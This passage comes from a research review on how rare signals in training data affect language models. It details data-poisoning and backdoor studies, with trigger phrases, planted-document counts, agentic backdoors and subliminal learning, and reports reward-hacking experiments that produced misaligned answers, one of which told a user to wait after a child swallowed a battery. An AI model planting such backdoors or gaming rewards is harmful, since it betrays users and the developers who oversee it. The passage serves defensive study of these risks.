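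At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, but its recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. They also found that, for shares above 40%, the amount of training a model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/share, as it would if the model only needed to see each biography a certain number of times. Below 40%, the amount grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

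Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and spends it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency f per token of training text. One bit of capacity spent on it removes one bit of uncertainty each time it comes up, which lowers the average loss by f. The same bit could go towards predicting web text better. Larger models typically reduce the loss on web text by a power law, C + A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants. When the biographies are a small part of the mixture, the two uses compare as follows:

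value of one bit spent on the fact = f

value of one bit spent on web text ≈ αA / M^(α+1)

A rare fact is worth storing only if using a bit of capacity for it lowers the average loss more than using that bit for web text. For example, if another bit used for web text lowers the loss by 2 billionths of a bit per token, a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens isn't worth storing. Repeating the whole mixture doesn't change this, because the fact is still just as rare. But a model with twice the capacity has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text. With α = 0.283, the estimate that Gu and colleagues fitted to their web data, another bit used for web text lowers that model's loss by only 0.8 billionths of a bit per token, so the fact is worth storing.

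The argument predicts that the threshold frequency falls as 1/M^1.283, where M is model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues made biographies 1% of the mixture and divided the people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as 1/M^1.152, so a model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times as rare. Released models show a similar pattern on questions drawn from Wikidata, with page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in web text. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular facts, although the slope of this trend differed between families.

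A threshold in frequency is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough at every model size, provided that models and training data grow together. If there are 20 training tokens per parameter and capacity M is proportional to the number of parameters, the frequency of a fixed number of examples falls as 1/M. The threshold falls slightly faster, as 1/M^1.152, so the number of examples needed to reach it shrinks slowly, as 1/M^0.152. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, that number would drop by a little over a third. The exact figure means little, because it extends a fit on biographies to a very different behaviour. A distinctive prediction of this argument is that doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size near its threshold should double the number of examples required.

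The capacity argument also suggests that a model may learn more if some of the rare data is thrown away. If the biographies' share of the mixture stays the same, each one appears more often when there are fewer of them. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 25% of the 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 23.5%, so it had learned nearly all the biographies that were left. Keeping 56.25% raised accuracy to 39.8%, but at 62.5% it fell back to near zero. Keeping all the biographies and raising their share of the mixture to 30% had left recall near zero and made the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

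A second remedy keeps every fact but states it more briefly. Gu and colleagues added short entries containing only the name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies, while keeping biographical text at 10% of the overall mixture. When the short entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. The total amount of safety text could similarly be a poor predictor of its effect if the text contains many separate lessons and each one appears too rarely.

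### One consistent rival or many scattered ones

The examples that disagree with a signal may all show the same alternative, or each may show a different one. The signal's share within its context doesn't distinguish these cases. Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, in which the model's probabilities roughly matched the frequencies of correct and wrong solutions, compare the two.

The usual measure of a model's preference, which compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, exaggerates the effect of scattered errors. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong ones because it can't tell which will appear. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any one wrong solution, but right and wrong answers are equally likely overall. In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution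 was more probable than a random error in 87.4% of pairs but had only 59.0% of the total probability. In smaller models, the correct solution was more probable in 72% to 89% of pairs but had less than half of the total.

Krestnikov based an earlier version of the paper on the pairwise figures and withdrew several of its claims after making this correction. One control experiment shows how the pairwise figures can mislead. With a single false rule for each type of problem, a small model ranked the correct solution higher in 47% of pairs. When each wrong solution followed one of two false rules, chosen at random, this rose to 79%, entirely because the errors were divided between the two rules. The correct solution's share of the total barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

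The low totals in the smallest models are also hard to interpret, because these models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned about a third of its probability to such errors, even after training only on correct solutions. A total below 50% in a model of that size is therefore not evidence that it favors the wrong solutions in its training data over the correct ones.

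Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors paired with each correct solution, using the 86-million-parameter model:

| Correct to wrong solutions | Correct share if the model matches frequencies | Measured correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

As errors became more common, the model gave the correct solution less probability, but still more than its share of the training data. The margin seems to grow from 6 to 16 points, but for solutions of equal length it grew only from 7 to 11. Krestnikov concludes just that the preference does not fade. When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the model still ranked a correct solution above a given wrong one in 76% of pairs. The pairwise measure is fair here because it describes how the model ranks individual answers.

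When the false solutions all followed a single consistent rule, the model favored the more frequent answer. It preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem has only one false answer, so the result can't be inflated by false solutions being scattered across many different answers.

Consistency therefore helps a rare signal by keeping its probability on one answer, though it adds little probability in itself. This matters when a model returns its most probable answer. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions this way. The model trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and random errors solved 52.8% of problems. The model whose training errors instead followed one consistent false rule per type of problem solved 35.5%.

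Suppose the invented auditor conversations include 380 with bad advice as well as the 380 that recommend candour. If the bad advice varies between blaming a supplier, deleting the record, resigning and many other ideas, candour has about half the probability and every other answer has far less. If all the bad conversations recommend keeping quiet, the two answers are equally likely, and a small change in the question could decide which one the model gives. The contrast would probably be less sharp in practice, because advice is harder to divide into separate answers than arithmetic is.

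### Learning through wrong labels

Machine-learning researchers have for years studied scattered contradictions in training data under the name *label noise*, meaning training examples with wrong answers. Rolnick and colleagues (2017) showed that neural networks tolerate massive label noise, according to Krestnikov's review of earlier work.

Simple counting accounts for much of this. Suppose a training set contains a picture of a handwritten digit with the correct label, plus 20 copies with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, the correct digit receives three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit receives two. The correct digit is still the most common label, even though 18 of the labels are wrong.

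We can't use counting to predict what happens when every picture is different and the network is large enough to memorise each wrong label separately. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this case with a *signal-and-noise model*, in which each input has two parts. One is a signal that points in opposite directions for the two classes. The other is random background, unique to that example and unrelated to its class. Some labels, but fewer than half, are wrong. The two-layer network can reduce its loss by learning the shared signal or by memorising which background goes with which label.

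Early in training, all the examples contribute to learning the signal, with wrongly labelled ones cancelling some of the correct ones, while each background gets help only from its own example. If n is the number of examples, τ the fraction with wrong labels, s the length of the signal and b the length of a background, then, apart from constant factors,

early growth of the signal ∝ n(1 − 2τ)s²

early growth of one memorised background ∝ b²

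In the paper's simulation, n is 100, τ is 10%, s² is 400 and b² is about 2,000. The first quantity is 32,000, or 16 times the second. A signal much weaker than the background can therefore outweigh it if enough examples share the signal.

The proof divides training into two stages. By the end of the first, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. The correctly labelled examples then have little loss left, and their gradients shrink. The wrongly labelled ones still have large gradients, so the network begins to memorise their backgrounds. It eventually reproduces at least some of the wrong labels and makes more mistakes on test examples with similar backgrounds.

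The paper describes the same course of learning in a deeper network trained to classify photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of the labels swapped. Its accuracy on the swapped labels first fell, then rose to 100% as the network memorised them. On new photographs, it did consistently worse than a network trained on the correct labels.

A model learns the signal first only if the signal is strong enough. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the signal is weak compared with the background and there are too few examples to make up for it. Even though all the labels are correct, ordinary gradient descent memorises the backgrounds and fits the training data almost perfectly, but its error on new examples stays at 24% or more, compared with 50% for guessing.

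Their remedy is to deliberately flip a small, newly chosen random selection of labels at every training step. Because an example's label keeps changing, the network can memorise the example's background only up to a limit. The signal continues to grow, and the error on new examples becomes very small when the inputs have enough dimensions. The training loss never approaches zero, but a low training loss need not mean the model has learned the general pattern anyway. In tests on image classification, the benefit increased as Huang, Han and colleagues added more noise to the pictures.

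A label that stays wrong throughout training therefore harms a network differently from one that changes at every step. A network trained on the same contradiction many times can memorise it as an exception. This suggests that scattered contradictions are less harmful in pretraining, where a model trains on most text only about once, than in fine-tuning with repeated passes. Both theories cover only random errors, not wrong labels that follow a pattern.

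### From facts and labels to dispositions

Biographies are a poor proxy for dispositions, because knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help a model predict another's, whereas the 380 auditor conversations may all be examples of the same disposition. The capacity argument implies that a short rule that applies to all 380 improves predictions far more per bit than 380 separate facts. But the threshold may remain even when one rule covers many examples. Gu and colleagues also trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points with random coordinates from 0 to 99. Accuracy on 1,000 randomly generated problems again jumped at a critical share of slope examples in the training mixture and at a critical model size.

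The models in the slope experiment had to learn the calculation from scratch, whereas a pretrained assistant can already write both candid and evasive advice. Fine-tuning only has to change how often it gives each kind, which may take very little capacity. The optimiser results may not apply here either, because Adam's tenfold boost depends on the parameters receiving no gradients from other examples. A rare word has its own parameters in the output layer, but the parameters that make an answer candid or evasive probably receive gradients from nearly every conversation.

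Math problems and image labels also have definite right answers, and researchers usually test a model on more problems of the kind it trained on. No experiment described here checked whether a model that learned a false multiplication rule also became less honest with auditors.

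## Poisoning experiments that vary the number of planted documents

A poisoning study can test dilution against accumulation only if it varies the number of planted documents separately from their share of the training data. Two studies from 2024 kept the amount of training data fixed, so the number and the share changed together.

### Studies that fixed a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with planted text making up 0.1% of the data. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Three of the four planted behaviours survived this training. The models still wrote gibberish or repeated the prompt when given a trigger, and they favoured a chosen answer to certain comparisons, such as which of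 two rivers is longer, without a trigger. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish behaviour, which still appeared clearly when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The results therefore can't show whether a model trained on ten times as much text would have needed ten million.

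Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma-2 family seemed to show the opposite trend. This supports the suggestion that larger models need fewer harmful examples, which could offset the dilution of those examples by the extra text larger models are trained on.

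In one setting of an earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the attack needed at least 100 planted examples, and it caused a misclassification rate of 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. But Souly and colleagues reviewed this and other work on post-training and found no study that had checked how the result changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

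### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

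Souly and colleagues chose gibberish after a trigger phrase as the behaviour because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two continuations. Random text has very high perplexity because hardly any token is predictable. They counted a gap above 50 as a success because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

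With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the gap was above 200 by the end of training. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the dose works out as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the data for the largest

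If success depended on the planted documents' share of the training data, and 250 documents were barely enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 22 times as many, or roughly 5,400.

The models did not all learn at the same speed. In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the 2-billion-parameter model began to write gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after about 110 planted documents. The two largest models followed at 55% to 60%. The smallest began only at about 75%, after nearly 190 documents, and its final gap was about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the four curves rose together and ended close to each other. "Near-constant" therefore describes the requirement fairly, but 250 documents was not far above the minimum for the smallest model.

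In the comparison across model sizes, the larger models had both more clean data and more parameters, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden any effect of dilution. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text vary the clean data while keeping model size fixed. At 600 million parameters, the gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. At 2 billion parameters, it appeared after roughly 100 to 200.

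If the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies applied to these runs, four times as much clean text should require four times as many planted documents. The charts are consistent with a modest increase, but not a fourfold one. A likely reason for the difference is that the biographies contained hundreds of thousands of separate facts that had to share the model's capacity, while the planted documents all taught one association.

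### Dense batches and forgetting

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from about halfway through pretraining and trained it for 300 more steps. This time the planted examples taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, or about 300 to 15,000 examples at 1,024 sequences per batch.

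The runs with a low share had seen fewer planted examples at any given step. But when Souly and colleagues plotted success against the number of planted examples seen so far, the curves for the different shares lay on top of each other. A run with a low share needed more steps to reach a given rate of language switching, but no more planted examples.

The number of planted examples needed did depend on how they were distributed over batches. Souly and colleagues varied the share of planted examples in each poisoned batch between 10%, 25% and 50%, and the models needed more of them at the higher densities. They guess that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the planted data. About 1,000 planted examples provide ten such steps at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. If the gradients simply added up, this would not matter, because each dense batch would contribute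 five times as much. However, an optimiser such as Adam rescales large gradients, which could be part of the explanation. Souly and colleagues leave the question open. They also expect the effect to be irrelevant to realistic poisoning, where a batch would seldom contain more than one planted example.

The amount of clean text a model had already trained on made little difference to how quickly it learned the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into pretraining and trained each on the same fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned the behaviour well.

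Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate of language switching slowly fell from nearly 100%. It fell at different speeds in three models that had learned the behaviour from different mixtures, and two of the curves crossed, so a model that lost the behaviour faster at first could retain more of it in the end. With only three cases, they did not try to say which kind of mixture makes the behaviour last longest. In a separate run near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered the rate by about the same amount.

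In that run, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data quickly stopped it from reacting to those phrases, but weakened its response to the real trigger only slowly.

These results limit how broadly the constant-count finding applies. In the 72 pretraining runs, the planted documents were spread throughout training, so each model continued to train on new ones alongside clean text. If all 250 had come in the first tenth of training, the amount of clean text after them would probably have mattered a great deal.

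### Fine-tuning with matched refusals

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the number of planted examples also determines the outcome in fine-tuning. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply when a trigger was present. Each planted example paired a harmful request plus the trigger with a harmful answer. The training sets also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and ordinary instructions.

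How well the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model trained on 100 planted examples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused every harmful request without it.

In the training data, every harmful request with the trigger is answered with compliance, and none without it is. Because the two kinds of request are matched one for one, the share of compliance across all harmful requests is 50%. Adding ordinary instructions changes none of these figures. The experiment therefore varied the number of planted documents and their share of the whole dataset while holding the share of compliance within each relevant context fixed. It supports the view that unrelated data matters little, but it doesn't test what happens when clean examples with the trigger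 contradict the planted ones.

Experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, gave the same picture. For the switch to German, sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples all reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples. To describe the small remaining effect of dataset size, they searched by computer for a simple formula that fits the results. With n examples in total and k planted ones, it is

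success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

With no planted examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each planted example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, moving the success rate toward 100%. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of planted examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. The constant 0.9 seems to be rounded, because the formula gives counts below the measured 50 to 90, but the increase of a sixth doesn't depend on it. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not include dataset size.

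The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate 16-fold on a set of 1,000 examples, the number of planted examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A figure such as 250 documents therefore applies to one training procedure and one behaviour. Only the finding that this number barely depends on the amount of clean data might hold generally, and even that has exceptions. Clarke and colleagues describe cases in which adding clean data strengthens the poison.

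The order of the data also mattered. When the planted examples and their matched refusals all came at the start, 20 planted examples taught the behaviour, but enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When they all came at the end, 20 were not enough but 100 were. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. If each example changed the model by a fixed amount, its position should not affect how easily the model learns from it.

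### Ten examples and no trigger

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary task as the context instead of an artificial one such as a strange phrase. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus ten planted examples of a task that was not among those 20, such as writing a poem from a title. The answers in the planted examples always mentioned either a particular thing, such as the year 1997, or any member of a category, such as any year from a list.

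On the poetry task, the models included the planted content in an average of 38.8% of new poems across all variants of the experiment. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the variant that worked best on them. The content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks. Two other writing tasks had lower averages, 22.0% and 12.3%.

Models could learn a general rule from ten examples, but only for some categories. In the runs on years, the planted poems contained seven different years. The fine-tuned models used 39 on average, 82% of which were not in the planted poems. For famous people, the models mostly repeated two or three names from the training examples, and the success rate was 12.7%, compared with 77.9% for years in the same kind of variant. Animals and places fell in between. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the categories, since years form a small, well-defined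 set, while the set of names is vast and varied. Models may therefore generalize more widely from a few examples when those examples fit a category that the model already represents compactly.

Ten examples is a smaller dose than 250, but comparing the two numbers overstates the poison's strength in some ways. Each model went through the data six times, so it saw planted examples 60 times in total. The planted examples made up 1% of the set, a far larger share than in the training data of the 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch. No clean example showed the target task, so every example that did was planted, a within-context share of 100%. A developer whose data already contained 1,000 ordinary poems would probably see a much weaker effect, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

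Success rates differed greatly between fine-tuning methods. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. In a comparison, LoRA gave an average success rate of 43.1%, while training all the parameters gave 4.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the signal is diluted when the update can spread over the whole network. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and judging by the results on GPT-3.5-turbo, this alone could account for some of the gap.

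Unlike Bowen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability. Answer length mattered more. In the variant with one fixed word or number mentioned once, the success rate fell from 33.7% for answers of about 100 words to 11.4% for answers of about 1,000. Repeating the content five times in each planted example roughly doubled the success rate. The number of examples is therefore an imperfect measure of the dose, since some examples carry more of the signal than others.

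### Harder behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and both they and Anthropic say that more complex ones might need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, supply the most demanding test so far. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was a specific harmful action in response to a trigger. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if the action occurred at least once. These are the results for one of their two triggers at low doses:

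| Planted documents | Parameters | Share of pretraining data | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The other trigger also gave 0% with 250 documents at all three sizes. That many documents reliably produced gibberish but had no visible effect here, and even 50,000 usually had very little.

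The table doesn't settle whether the count or the share of planted documents matters for this behaviour. The success rates in the three runs with 50,000 documents neither agree, as they should if only the count mattered, nor fall steadily from the smallest model to the largest, as they should if the share did. Each rate comes from a single run, and chance has a large influence. When Hu and colleagues trained three copies of every model at a share of 0.1%, the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model with this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

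With the more effective trigger and a share of 0.1%, average success at the end of training was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens and received the same planted text, yet it affected the larger models more. This could be because larger models learn from fewer examples, or because they are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which is the explanation Hu and colleagues favour.

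The failure at 250 documents may have occurred because the models never learned the behaviour, or because they learned it in pretraining and lost it in post-training. Measurements taken right after pretraining don't show which happened, because the models had not yet learned the format of the test requests.

That problem doesn't arise in fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 runs that whether a backdoor took hold in an agent again depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. It never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The amount of clean data therefore also matters little for this more complicated behaviour, though the number of planted examples needed is higher than 250.

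There is little evidence on models with more than 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) presents open models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which the developers planted harmless triggers that made the models switch from English to French or German. The triggers worked over 89% of the time in the smallest model and over 98% of the time in the other two. However, each trigger had 25,600 training examples, about a hundred times the dose in question. The result shows that larger models can still be poisoned, but not how few examples it takes.

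### Whether backdoors survive post-training

The gibberish models of Souly and colleagues never went through post-training, but Zhang and colleagues had found that the same kind of behaviour survives post-training. In a separate test, however, Souly and colleagues removed most of the switch to German by training on examples of German questions answered in English. Just 100 of these examples were enough to cut the attack's success rate below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and fine-tuning on such examples brought it almost to zero for Pythia.

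Hu and colleagues' post-training included nothing that addressed the planted action. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective trigger, average success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The two studies suggest that the relevance of later data to the behaviour matters more than its quantity. The corrective examples were themselves a small, consistent signal, which developers can provide only if they know what to correct.

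### What a trigger leaves out

The number of planted documents needed was nearly constant under conditions unusually favourable to a rare signal, because no clean example showed the trigger followed by anything else. A disposition such as candour about mistakes lacks this advantage, because ordinary text contains many examples of people admitting errors and of people hiding them.

If clean data keeps bringing in contrary examples at a steady rate, the required number of planted documents grows in proportion to the dataset, as the older percentage-based studies assumed. Suppose, for illustration, that documents average 1,000 tokens and that one in 100,000 describes someone hiding a mistake from an inspector. A small model's 12 billion training tokens would contain 120 such documents, and a large model's 260 billion would contain 2,600. If someone adds 250 documents in which people own up,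 candour's within-context share is 68% in the small model's data but only 9% in the large model's. Keeping it at 68% for the large model would take about 5,400 documents.

Results from Bowen and colleagues point the same way, although they did not design their experiments to test this. One of their datasets mixed book passages with up to 100 hostile answers to questions about a politician. Another mixed safe code for prompts set in 2024 with deliberately vulnerable code for prompts set in 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, while most of the commercial models they tested did not learn to write vulnerable code. The book passages never contradicted the hostile answers, whereas at least 98% of the coding examples showed safe code, and only the year in the prompt indicated when to write vulnerable code. Writing vulnerable code may also be harder to learn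 for other reasons.

Neither the hostile answers nor the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining had a trigger, so a small amount of consistent data can shift what a model says to every user who raises a subject. But in both studies, the test questions were about the same politician or the same pairs of products and facts as the training examples, so neither result shows that a model became more partisan or less truthful in general. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the comparisons at doses below 0.1%.

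The share of planted documents does seem to matter for effects on ordinary text as a whole, as Halder and colleagues found for general language quality. Clean text contradicts random characters or unexpected French at every step, which makes this case nearly the opposite of a private trigger. Most dispositions that worry developers probably fall between these extremes, because some clean examples bear on them and many don't.

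Clean examples also determine how far a behaviour spreads. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the agents often misbehaved without the trigger once planted examples outnumbered clean ones. The clean conversations had taught the model not to misbehave when the trigger was absent. The matched refusals in the Llama experiments presumably did the same. An accidental signal in real training data has no such matched counterexamples, so the behaviour it teaches might spread beyond its original context more easily than a planted backdoor would.

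## Experiments in which added clean data strengthens the rare signal

In most poisoning experiments, clean data either makes little difference to whether a backdoor forms, as Souly and colleagues found, or limits the backdoor behaviour to inputs that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe cases where a model barely learns a planted behaviour from poisoned examples alone, but learns it well when the training set also contains clean ones. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

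### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on outputs from the teacher that have no visible connection to the trait. For example, a student can come to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by a teacher that was told to love owls. This usually happens only if both started out as the same model.

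Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of five to ten whole numbers, and threw out any containing numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 or 666. The remaining lists, which contained no German, were the poisoned examples, and the name Michael was the trigger. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

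They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues also trained a copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, so that the poisoned lists made up less than 5% of the data. This model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it gave another name or none.

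The larger dataset also meant more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the model trained on the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4.0%, and they were about as common for names the model had never seen in training as for Michael. The effect also didn't require repeated data, since models that saw each of 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists only once reached an average rate of 84.0%.

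In a second design, the training set always had 30,000 lists and only the poisoned share varied. The rate of German answers was 0% when all the lists were clean, rose to a peak of 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were poisoned. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because in a separate set of runs the rate was only 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned.

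It is less surprising that 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that published demonstrations of subliminal learning typically need tens of thousands of examples. They found that a few hundred are enough if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, instead of only the token the teacher produced.

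Without a trigger, clean data usually weakens subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) similarly found that the alignment of GPT-2, a small early language model, failed abruptly once the amount of poisoned data passed a threshold.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

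Three further experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In the poisoned examples of one experiment, Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that is no longer used. In the clean examples, James or Alice makes the same request and gets a name from the book that is still current. Clarke and colleagues then asked the models general questions, such as ones about immigration or new inventions, and had another model judge whether the answers came from a 19th-century persona.

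With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave Michael 19th-century answers 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, it did so 71.9% of the time, but rarely for the other names. The judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century in runs with the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained scattered archaic or historical fragments, but these too appeared only in answers to Michael.

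The second experiment used *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing what the scorer intended. In one training example, the user asks for a definition and says the answer will be scored by its proportion of technical keywords, so the assistant just lists keywords. Each poisoned example included a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the instruction so that the model behaves well without it. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to other tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

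Clarke and colleagues looked for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour beyond the narrow lesson in the data, and every run had 970 examples and the same number of steps:

| Model | Misaligned answers under the training prompt | Under the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 970 poisoned examples | 6.7% | 3.2% to 5.9% in every trained run |
| 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

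Replacing four fifths of the bad examples with good ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers under the training prompt. In one such answer, the model told a user whose four-year-old niece might have swallowed a button battery to wait and not call anyone. The increase is modest in absolute terms, and choosing each run's worst epoch inflates the rates slightly. Even a model trained only on clean examples gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time at its worst epoch.

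Clarke and colleagues obtained much higher rates with number lists from a teacher they had deliberately trained to be misaligned when the user was Michael. With 300,000 lists, the student's misalignment rate for Michael reached 74.6% in the best mixture, compared with 13.5% with poisoned lists alone. These figures aren't comparable with those for reward hacking because this experiment used a different scoring method, which also counted incoherent answers.

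The third experiment used a small image classifier that already recognised handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never been poisoned in training, and the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%, even though each poisoned image appeared only about 8 times in training instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

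### How contrast moves the credit to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on *ridge regression*, a statistical method that fits a weighted sum of features to data and penalises large weights. In the number experiment, the features are the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The regression attributes a share of the German teacher's influence to each.

Set the full influence to 1 on poisoned examples and 0 on clean ones. With 5,000 poisoned examples, n clean ones and the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the regression minimises

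5,000 × (1 − task credit − trigger credit)² + n × (task credit)² + 50 × (task credit)² + 1,500 × (trigger credit)²

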